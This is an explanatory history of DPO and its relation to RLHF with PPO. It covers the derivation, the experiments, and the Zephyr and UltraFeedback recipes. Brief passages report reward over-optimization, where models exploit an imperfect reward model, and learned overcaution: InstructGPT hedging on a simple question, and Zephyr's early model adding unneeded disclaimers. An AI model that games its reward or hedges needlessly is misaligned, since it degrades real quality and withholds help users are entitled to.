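# The spread of direct preference optimization, and whether it diversified how language models are post-trained

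## Preference training before DPO, and the parts that can differ

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. All later training is called post-training. One part of it, preference training, uses judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method of preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to train on such judgments without reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that earlier pipelines relied on. By the end of 2024, DPO and its successors had become a common choice among developers who publish their models' weights.

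How much this changed depends on what came before, and the usual point of comparison is a pipeline that OpenAI published in March 2022.

### The pipeline of 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to supply the human judgments. The contractors first wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that used about 13,000 prompts.

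For a second set of 33,000 prompts, the labelers ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt instead of writing responses themselves. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair, labeled with which response is better (chosen) and which is worse (rejected), is a preference pair. OpenAI dropped the ties and trained a separate network, called a reward model, on the remaining pairs. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score.

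In the last stage, the SFT model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The pipeline became a template because of its results. Labelers preferred outputs from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred outputs from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

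### From rankings to scores

When people choose the better of two responses, they don't score either one, so training a model to score responses from these choices requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rate competitors from match results. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) brought it into this line of work, using people's comparisons of short clips of a system's behavior. The paper compared this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

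For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the formula is:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers either one. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

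Training the reward model then means choosing its weights so that the verdicts in the data become as probable as possible. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen response one point below. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

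Reward models of this kind fit human verdicts only moderately well. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of labelers from a held-out group 70% of the time. Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*, a lecture at Stanford, gave 65 to 75% as the common range. The labelers themselves agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a much higher figure was hardly available. (That 73% is a different quantity from the 73% above. Two people who each follow the formula on a pair one point apart will agree with each other only 61% of the time.)

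### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

Anyone who uses the formula assumes that each response to a prompt has one fixed score, whoever is judging. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt does not change them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations to 0.

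The model also cannot represent circular preferences. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model implies that people choose A over C 88% of the time. It cannot describe a group that prefers A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone.

The most consequential assumption of the Bradley-Terry formula is perhaps how it treats disagreement. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, worked out what one must assume about labelers for the formula to hold: every response has a true value, each labeler perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between a labeler's biases on any two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. The formula therefore treats a labeler with settled and unusual values as a source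 of noise. If half of the labelers always prefer a blunt answer and the other half always prefer a gentle one, the best-fitting scores for the two answers are equal, as they would be if no labeler had a preference.

More data of the same kind would not necessarily fix this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), reports that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden groups of annotators, whereas rankings of three or more responses can. InstructGPT's labelers produced such rankings, but the pipeline broke them into pairs.

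Preference data also differs from chess in how often each competitor is compared. Sun and colleagues note that in Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models that applies the same formula, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. A response in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other response, once. That single result isn't enough to estimate its score, so the reward model has to infer the score from the text, using what the response has in common with others. As a result, a trait that labelers tend to favor, such as length or caution, can raise scores even on prompts where it doesn't improve the response.

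None of this makes the formula a mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* defends it as a tractable likelihood for comparisons and denies that it implies human values are a single number. Whether the simplification does harm is an empirical question, and the dispute over it began with identity preference optimization (IPO), a method from October 2023.

### The KL penalty and PPO

If the reward model were perfect, one could train the language model to score as high as possible and stop there. Because it is an approximation, its scores are trustworthy mainly for responses similar to those it was trained on, and a language model that optimizes against them for long enough arrives at responses that score well and read badly. This is over-optimization: training so far against an imperfect measure of quality that true quality falls. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from a frozen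 copy of the starting model, the reference model. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, with π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the objective is to maximize:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model in training produces. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02. At that setting, the log ratio, summed over the tokens of a response, must reach 50 before the penalty cancels one point of reward, so π can move quite far from π_ref.

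The penalty keeps the model where the reward model is accurate, and it also helps preserve variety, since without it the model could settle on one high-scoring answer to each prompt. It did not stop InstructGPT from losing ground on several public benchmarks during PPO. In an experiment on the smallest model, OpenAI could not undo the loss even with β at 100 times its usual value. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked much better, and the published InstructGPT models were trained this way.

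Maximizing the objective is awkward because a language model writes by drawing tokens one at a time. A draw is a discrete event, so one cannot trace, by ordinary calculus, how a small change in the weights would change the score of the finished text. PPO works around this by trial. At OpenAI's settings one round went roughly as follows:

1. The model in training, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy, writes a response to each of 512 prompts.
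2. The reward model scores the finished responses, and the reference model supplies the probabilities that enter the penalty.
3. A fourth network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the prediction and the actual outcome shows whether the token turned out better or worse than expected.
4. An update raises the probability of the tokens that did better than expected and lowers that of the others. A limit, the clip ratio, removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than about 20% in one round. The value model learns from its own errors in the same step.

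The changed policy then writes the next batch. OpenAI ran 256,000 such trials, or about 500 rounds.

*HetRL* (2025), a paper on running this kind of training across mixed hardware, counts six computing tasks in each round. One of them, generation, has to finish before the others can start. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives this wait as a main reason PPO is slow, along with the memory needed to hold several models at once. The standard number of models is four, according to both the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Efficient RLHF* (2023). The experiments in *Efficient RLHF* left out full PPO training because of its extreme cost.

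*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the memory required at 40 bytes per parameter, compared with 18 for supervised fine-tuning. For a model of 7 billion parameters, this is about 280 gigabytes. The estimate assumes four models of equal size, but the sizes can differ. OpenAI, for example, paired its 175-billion-parameter policy with reward and value models of 6 billion. Memory was a tighter constraint for those who wanted a large reward model. Lambert reported that a policy and a reward model of 70 billion parameters each barely fit on a very large node of Google's TPU processors.

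PPO's demands were tolerable for OpenAI. The company reported that the PPO run for its largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second), about twelve times as much as supervised fine-tuning but under 2% of what pretraining GPT-3 had taken. A university group or small company that starts from somebody else's pretrained model does no pretraining itself, so PPO makes up a much larger share of its computation. It also has to deal with PPO's memory use, slow sampling and many settings to tune. DPO was a response to these difficulties.

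### Five parts at which pipelines can differ

Lambert divides the problem into two questions, how to implement the reward and how to optimize it. Raheja and Pochhi use three axes: the preference model, the regularization that keeps the model close to its reference, and the distribution of the data. A somewhat finer division is useful for a history of what developers changed, since they can replace any of the following parts and leave the rest alone.

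1. The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights. In InstructGPT it was PPO.
2. The statistical model links labels to values. In InstructGPT it was Bradley-Terry, with all labelers pooled.
3. The form of the feedback was the preference pair. It could also be a full ranking, a single response with a mark of good or bad, or a correction that a labeler writes into the response.
4. The source of the data covers prompts, responses and labels. OpenAI took its prompts mostly from customers of its own service, its responses mostly from its own supervised models, and its labels from contractors. Other developers download responses that unrelated models wrote, or use AI feedback, in which a language model gives the labels or ratings in place of a person.
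5. The starting model and the reference model determine what training can build on and what the penalty holds it to. In InstructGPT one SFT model served as both.

In practice, changing the optimizer usually changes the data too. PPO requires responses newly generated by the model in training (on-policy data), while DPO in its original form requires only pairs collected beforehand (offline data). Raheja and Pochhi call their axes orthogonal, but their table lists both reinforcement learning methods as online and all five alternatives as offline. The link isn't strictly necessary, since they also describe a variant of DPO that collects new responses during training. Still, a comparison between a PPO model and a DPO model may reflect a difference in data as well as in optimizer.

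### Different methods, same errors

A new optimizer does not by itself produce new mistakes. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed the relevant factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labeling was the cause. They had instructed labelers to reward epistemic humility, so labelers may have favored answers that hedged, which the reward model then learned to score highly. They did not test this explanation. But if it is right, PPO only passed the labelers' preference on to the model, and any other algorithm that fits the same pairs well would also push the model to hedge.

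Replacing the labelers while keeping their instructions might not help much either. The accuracy of Ouyang and colleagues' reward models fell by less than three percentage points on labelers whose judgments were not in the training data. This is useful for predicting preferences, but it suggests that a second team of labelers may make similar errors, at least if it comes from the same vendors and follows the same guidelines.

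Conversely, two developers may run identical PPO code on different labels and get models with quite different faults. Counting the algorithms in use therefore cannot show whether models fail alike, which requires comparing their errors on each input. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a set of prompts. Both would fail on about 1% of the prompts if their errors were independent, and on 10% if their errors coincided entirely. Any excess over 1% is correlated failure, which doesn't change either model's average score.

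## May 2023: DPO removes the reinforcement learning step and keeps the objective

When DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce the InstructGPT pipeline on openly available models. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that most models called aligned had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. DPO, developed by Rafailov and colleagues, mainly at Stanford, offered a way to train on the same preference pairs, toward the same objective, with a single loss function.

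DPO uses a formula for the policy that maximizes PPO's objective under any given reward function. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy, so one can fit the policy to the preference pairs as if it were a reward model.

### The derivation

The starting point is the objective of the 2022 pipeline, average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. With the penalty written out for each response, the task is to find the π that maximizes:

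E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization and brings everything under one logarithm:

E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)))]

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this would be the KL divergence between π and that distribution, which is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. The values in the denominator do not add up to 1. But one can divide them by their sum over all responses, Z(x), and this only adds a constant that π cannot affect. The best policy is therefore:

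π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. At β = 0.1, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7. A difference of 0.5 multiplies the ratio by 148. Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work, where it had been of limited use because nobody can compute Z(x) exactly. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

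Their own contribution was to solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It compares a response's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model, and anyone who has both models can compute it. The second term still contains Z(x).

It disappears when one substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both scores contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

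P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

The cancellation works only because both responses answer the same prompt. If y₁ answered a prompt x₁ and y₂ answered a different prompt x₂, the difference β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) would remain, and it is as hard to compute as before. For the same reason, the derivation gives no way to learn from a single response labeled good or bad.

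Rafailov and colleagues proved that dropping Z(x) does not limit which rewards the method can learn. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Each family of such functions has exactly one member that equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. The proof requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero. Raheja and Pochhi add that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where that probability is very small.

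What remains is to put the model in training, π, in the place of the unknown optimum and make the observed choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

This is the loss that OpenAI used for its reward model, with the implicit reward substituted for r.

### What an update does

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has already changed the model's probabilities for one pair of responses. The chosen response is now 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, a log ratio of +2. The rejected response is about a twentieth as probable as it was, a log ratio of −3. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin between them is 0.5. The modelled chance that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is 0.47.

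With r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss on a pair is:

−β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

(In the appendix of the DPO paper, the two terms inside σ stand in the wrong order. The version in the main text is correct.)

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ in front of it is a weight that increases with how wrong the model is about the pair. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, because the model is identical to the reference model at the start of training. The pair above has a weight of σ(−0.5), or 0.38. If the model ranked it the wrong way round by the same margin, the weight would be 0.62. A pair ranked correctly by a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, so it contributes very little to the update.

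The weight appears to matter. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a baseline that raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. Asked to summarize forum posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over.

β enters the loss as a multiplier on the log ratios. At β = 0.5, the same log ratios of +2 and −3 give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of only 0.08, so training loses interest in the pair after a much smaller movement away from the reference model. This is all that is left of the KL penalty. In PPO, the penalty applies to each response that the model generates during training. In DPO, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, the constraint holds only at the optimum and not on the way there. The loss also depends only on the difference between the log ratios. It is the same for −1 and −6 as for +2 and −3, so it can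 fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, which later work identified as a real problem.

Each DPO training step needs only the probabilities that two models assign to two fixed texts, so it requires no sampling, separate reward model or value model. A developer can also run the reference model over the whole dataset beforehand and store the results. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on preference training, Lambert says this halves peak memory. The core of the loss takes four or five lines of code.

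Lambert uses the term "direct alignment algorithms" for methods, like DPO, that train on feedback data without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. One such method, Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC-HF), came out slightly before DPO but did not catch on, which Lambert attributes to a combination of luck and effectiveness.

### When DPO and PPO reach the same policy

For a single pair, one can state the optimum that DPO shares with the two-stage route, a reward model followed by PPO. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives it from the share of people, α, who prefer y_w to y_l:

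π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = (π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

If 73% of people prefer the chosen response and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the chosen response over the rejected one by about 21,000. Because the probabilities of whole responses differ enormously, even this may not make the chosen response more likely. If the rejected response was a million times as probable under the reference model, the optimal policy would still produce it more often.

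The proof assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the model is expressive enough and that optimization is perfect. Each of these assumptions can fail, and the pairs in a real dataset may not cover the responses that matter.

The Bradley-Terry formula fails when people's preferences form cycles, or when a dataset pools people who want different things. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, adopt the formula for most of their analysis but concede that it is not a reasonable assumption for data from many raters. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the effect of this failure on DPO as less studied, and cites an analysis that traces part of the error to cycles in pooled preferences. Unlike the other conditions, though, this one should not be necessary for DPO to match reward modeling. Both methods fit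 the same formula to the same pairs, so if both are fully expressive and reach their optimum, they should arrive at the same policy, with the same error, even when the formula is wrong.

DPO is especially vulnerable to poor data coverage because its loss includes only the responses in the dataset, so nothing directly controls the probability of responses unlike any of them. PPO generates such responses during training, so the reward model scores them and the KL penalty applies to them. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) compares bounds on how far each method can fall short of the best policy. The bound for the two-stage route requires the data to cover only the policies close to the reference model. It is never worse than the DPO bound and can be much better.

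But sampling more responses doesn't supply new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues proved that DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward model have the same optimum, regardless of how many preference pairs there are or which responses they cover, provided that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions. If the objective includes a reference model, the policy class must also contain the optimum. Under those assumptions, both methods give an uncovered response the same arbitrary score. So poor coverage matters for the comparison mainly because reward models and policies generalize differently in practice.

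That leads to expressiveness. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its policy, so there was little reason to expect the two to represent the same things. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method wins if data is unlimited and optimization exact:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
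|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both reach the optimum | DPO reaches it, the two-stage route may not |
| **Policy cannot represent the optimum** | The two-stage route finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win |

They checked this on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They used an online variant of DPO that collects new pairs during training. The two-stage route did better than DPO when only the policy was weak. DPO did better when only the reward model was weak and also when both were, which they attributed to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

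A policy that is too weak may be the more common of these cases. A reward model only has to score a finished text, but an optimal policy has to encode, at every token, how well the text is likely to turn out from there, which Shi and colleagues argue is harder to represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes how, when the policy cannot express the true reward, DPO settles on an approximation that depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. The resulting policy may reverse some of the preferences, or even get a lower average reward than the starting model.

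Neither method reaches its optimum with finite data and training. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n pairs, the error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks no faster than d/n once n is large, whereas a reward model's error can shrink at roughly (k log d)/n if the estimator exploits the sparsity. For an estimator that is efficient to compute, they prove only a rate of √((k log d)/n). In a small experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, separate reward models did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank. PPO is also difficult to optimize, which probably explains part of what Rafailov and colleagues observed in 2023.

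### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The most controlled task was to continue a movie review so that it was positive. The prompts were the first two to eight tokens of IMDb reviews, and an existing sentiment classifier provided the true reward. A fine-tuned GPT-2 model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and the researchers used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs from each set of four. They made 22 training runs across the methods, with different settings for how far a model could move from the reference model. Every 100 steps they measured the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model, since a model can get a higher reward by moving further away from it.

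DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence. It beat PPO with a learned reward model and PPO with the true reward, which was the classifier's own scores. Shi and colleagues later attributed the result to a weak reward model, because the learned one started from GPT-2 and trained for only three epochs. That cannot explain why DPO also beat the runs with the true reward. Those runs pursued the same objective with no error in the reward, so their shortfall must have come from the optimization. The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimize than those implementations of PPO, but weaker evidence of what a better-tuned PPO could do.

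The second task, summarizing Reddit posts, used human preferences that OpenAI had published with earlier work. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with human-written ones. The results depended on sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At a temperature of 0, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%, its best result at any temperature tested. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve performance, which suggests that the rejected summaries contained useful information.

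A four-point gap is small for an automated judge, so a direct comparison by people is more informative. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when asked for a summary that was both precise and concise, but 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better. The researchers used the first prompt for their main results because GPT-4's choices then agreed better with people's. People agreed with one another on 65% of these comparisons.

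They also tested both summarization models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. These results show no sign that the additional unlabeled Reddit prompts used to train PPO helped it generalize.

The single-turn dialogue experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label for the better one. The model was Pythia-2.8B, and GPT-4 compared its responses with the ones that people had chosen in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses. It matched or beat a baseline that requires much more computation, because it generates 128 responses to every prompt and uses a reward model to pick the best.

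This experiment contains no real comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same dataset but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the untuned Pythia-2.8B, so they used the best-of-128 baseline as a rough proxy for PPO. The case that DPO was at least as good as PPO on human preferences therefore rested on summarization, with one base model and one dataset. Later comparisons, at larger scale and with better-tuned PPO, were less favorable to DPO.

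Rafailov and colleagues left several questions open. They considered the news result only initial evidence that DPO generalizes as well as an explicit reward model does, and asked whether a DPO model could make use of unlabeled prompts by labeling its own responses. They also asked what over-optimization would look like in DPO, and whether it explained why the win rate fell slightly late in training in the dialogue experiment. Removing the separate reward model doesn't rule out over-optimization, because the implicit reward is also estimated from a limited set of pairs, and a model can train too far against it.

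### Which parts DPO changed

DPO entirely replaced the optimizer, one of the five parts in which pipelines can differ. It used a single stage of gradient descent on a classification loss instead of training a reward model and then running PPO. It kept the same statistical model, Bradley-Terry, but moved it from the reward model's loss to the policy's, and one score per response still had to represent all labelers.

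The form of the feedback also stayed the same in practice, although the derivation allows for more than pairs. Rafailov and colleagues extended it to full rankings through the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response out of all K, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each choice is among responses to one prompt, so Z(x) cancels every time. For a ranking y₁, …, y_K from best to worst, with r̂ₖ for the implicit reward of yₖ, the probability is:

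P(ranking) = ∏ₖ e^(r̂ₖ) / (e^(r̂ₖ) + … + e^(r̂_K))

With two responses, this reduces to Bradley-Terry. A developer with rankings like those of OpenAI's labelers could have used them whole instead of splitting them into pairs, but Lambert reports that this version is far less common in practice. Using whole rankings would not have solved the problem of disagreement by itself, because this version also assumes one reward function for everybody.

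DPO kept the reference model in the same role, and the SFT model was still the recommended choice. DPO works the same way whether the preference labels come from contractors, a sentiment classifier or another language model.

DPO changed the training data only in the responses. Unlike PPO, it does not train on fresh responses from the model, and it has no use for unlabeled prompts. Rafailov and colleagues described a procedure in which developers sample pairs of responses from their own SFT model and have people label them, but they expected that many developers would prefer to reuse public datasets. They reused public datasets themselves in two of their three experiments. The summarization pairs came from a different SFT model, and the dialogue pairs came from a large model that they could not identify. For dialogue, they first fine-tuned Pythia on the chosen responses so that the reference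 model would at least resemble the source of the data. This workaround let a group train on preferences without hiring labelers or generating responses.

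## Late 2023: Zephyr, Tülu 2 and the UltraFeedback dataset

Developers debated DPO through the summer of 2023, but the first widely noticed model trained with it came out more than four months after the method was published. In October, a team at Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing open models, released Zephyr-7B-β. In November, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 2, which included a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe. Both teams used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many language models, rated by GPT-4, so the recipe that spread that winter combined a new loss function with a new source of labels.

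### What DPO replaced

Most open-weight developers of 2023 had stopped at supervised fine-tuning and had no PPO pipeline to abandon, so few of them fit the common description of DPO's spread as a shift away from PPO. Alpaca, from March 2023, was trained on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. Vicuna, from the same month, was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) compared its model with ten other open-weight chat models and listed how each had been trained. Seven had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. The other three were Meta's Llama 2-Chat and two sizes of Xwin-LM.

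*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) similarly reported that developers of closed models used preference feedback widely, while developers of open models hardly used it. The first reason it gave was a lack of data.

Some early open chat models were trained with PPO. In *Aligning open language models*, his slides for an April 2024 Stanford lecture, Lambert calls StableVicuna, from April 2023, the first of these and says it was ahead of its time. Xwin-LM followed in September, but its developers published no paper and few details, so others could learn little from it.

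There is no clear evidence that companies with a working reinforcement learning pipeline gave it up either. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, wrote in *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, that he had yet to hear of a commercial model trained with DPO and knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it. This is hearsay, but it agrees with the rest of the evidence. Most of DPO's first users were adding a stage of training that they had previously left out.

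### The delay until autumn

Lambert recalls that it took until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work. The most important setting seems to have been the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Interconnects gives 3 × 10⁻⁴ as the usual default, which is 600 times higher. Zephyr's supervised stage used a rate 40 times higher than its DPO stage.

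Why DPO needs such small steps is not settled, but one possible reason is that the implicit reward adds up over all the tokens of a response. An UltraFeedback response averages about 305 tokens. Suppose training makes every token of the chosen response 5% more probable and every token of the rejected response 5% less probable. At β = 0.1, the margin between them is then about 3, and the pair has little weight left in the gradient. A very slight change in the model is therefore enough to fit the data, so an ordinary learning rate would probably overshoot.

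Suitable data was also hard to find. Anthropic's public helpfulness data had 118,263 pairs, but its responses averaged only 95 tokens. OpenAI's summarization data covered a single task. Open Assistant, a volunteer project, yielded about 18,000 pairs of more general conversation. UltraFeedback, which appeared in October 2023, had 340,025 pairs on a wide range of tasks, with much longer responses.

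### From prompts to pairs in UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues, led from Tsinghua University, started with 63,967 prompts from six public collections. They drew 20,000 from ShareGPT, the shared ChatGPT conversations that Vicuna's developers had used. Another 10,000 came from UltraChat, which contains dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-turbo, and 10,000 from Evol-Instruct, which contains synthetic instructions. Most of the rest came from FLAN, a collection of standard language-processing tasks. They also included the prompts of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

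UltraFeedback used 17 models to write responses. Three were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's Bard), ten were fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 models, and four came from other open families. Four of the 17, picked at random, answered each prompt, which gave about 256,000 responses. The pool included large and small versions of the same model, so that a given style of writing would sometimes accompany a good answer and sometimes a bad one. The instructions accompanying the prompts also varied, and some asked a model to emphasize honesty, for example.

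GPT-4 then received all four responses to each prompt together and scored each response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written standard for every score and had to write a justification. Because GPT-4 was among the 17 models, it must also have rated its own responses. If every model was equally likely to be picked, this happened on almost a quarter of the prompts.

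Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three students on 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another (55% to 58%). Ties counted as a third possible verdict, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 did worse on coding, math and logic, where its verdicts differed from the students'. When an expert worked out the correct answers to those problems, the result was close to the students' verdicts.

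But average agreement doesn't show whether the errors are systematic. Some individual quirks cancel out when several people label a dataset, but when a single model is the judge, any consistent bias affects all 63,967 prompts.

The dataset contained ratings, but DPO requires preference pairs. Tunstall and colleagues averaged the four scores of each response, used the response with the highest average as the chosen one, and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random instead of always using the worst response because they wanted more variety and a harder task. This method keeps only one of the six possible pairs.

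Converting the scores into preference pairs loses information. Suppose four responses have average scores of 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 1.5. The 4.5 response may be paired with a rejected response that scored 4.25 or one that scored 1.5, and the DPO loss treats both pairs the same because it does not use the size of the gap. Averaging also hides the reason for a preference, since a truthful but unhelpful response can receive the same average as a helpful but untruthful one.

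### Zephyr-7B-β

Hugging Face first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, at the time the strongest open base model of its size, on UltraChat. Training on all 1.47 million dialogues produced a model that made capitalization errors and tended to open with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization and filtered out such replies, which left about 200,000 dialogues. They trained on these for one epoch, then ran three epochs of DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs with β = 0.1. The experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, and the team hired no annotators.

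"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" evaluates the model mainly on two benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and reports how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2-Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons and Llama 2-Chat won 92.7%. Zephyr was much worse than commercial models at math and coding.

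How much of this was due to DPO? Tunstall and colleagues trained several versions of the model for one epoch per stage:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| The same, then more fine-tuning on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| The same as the first row, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1 |
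| DPO without supervised fine-tuning | 4.76 | 30.8 |

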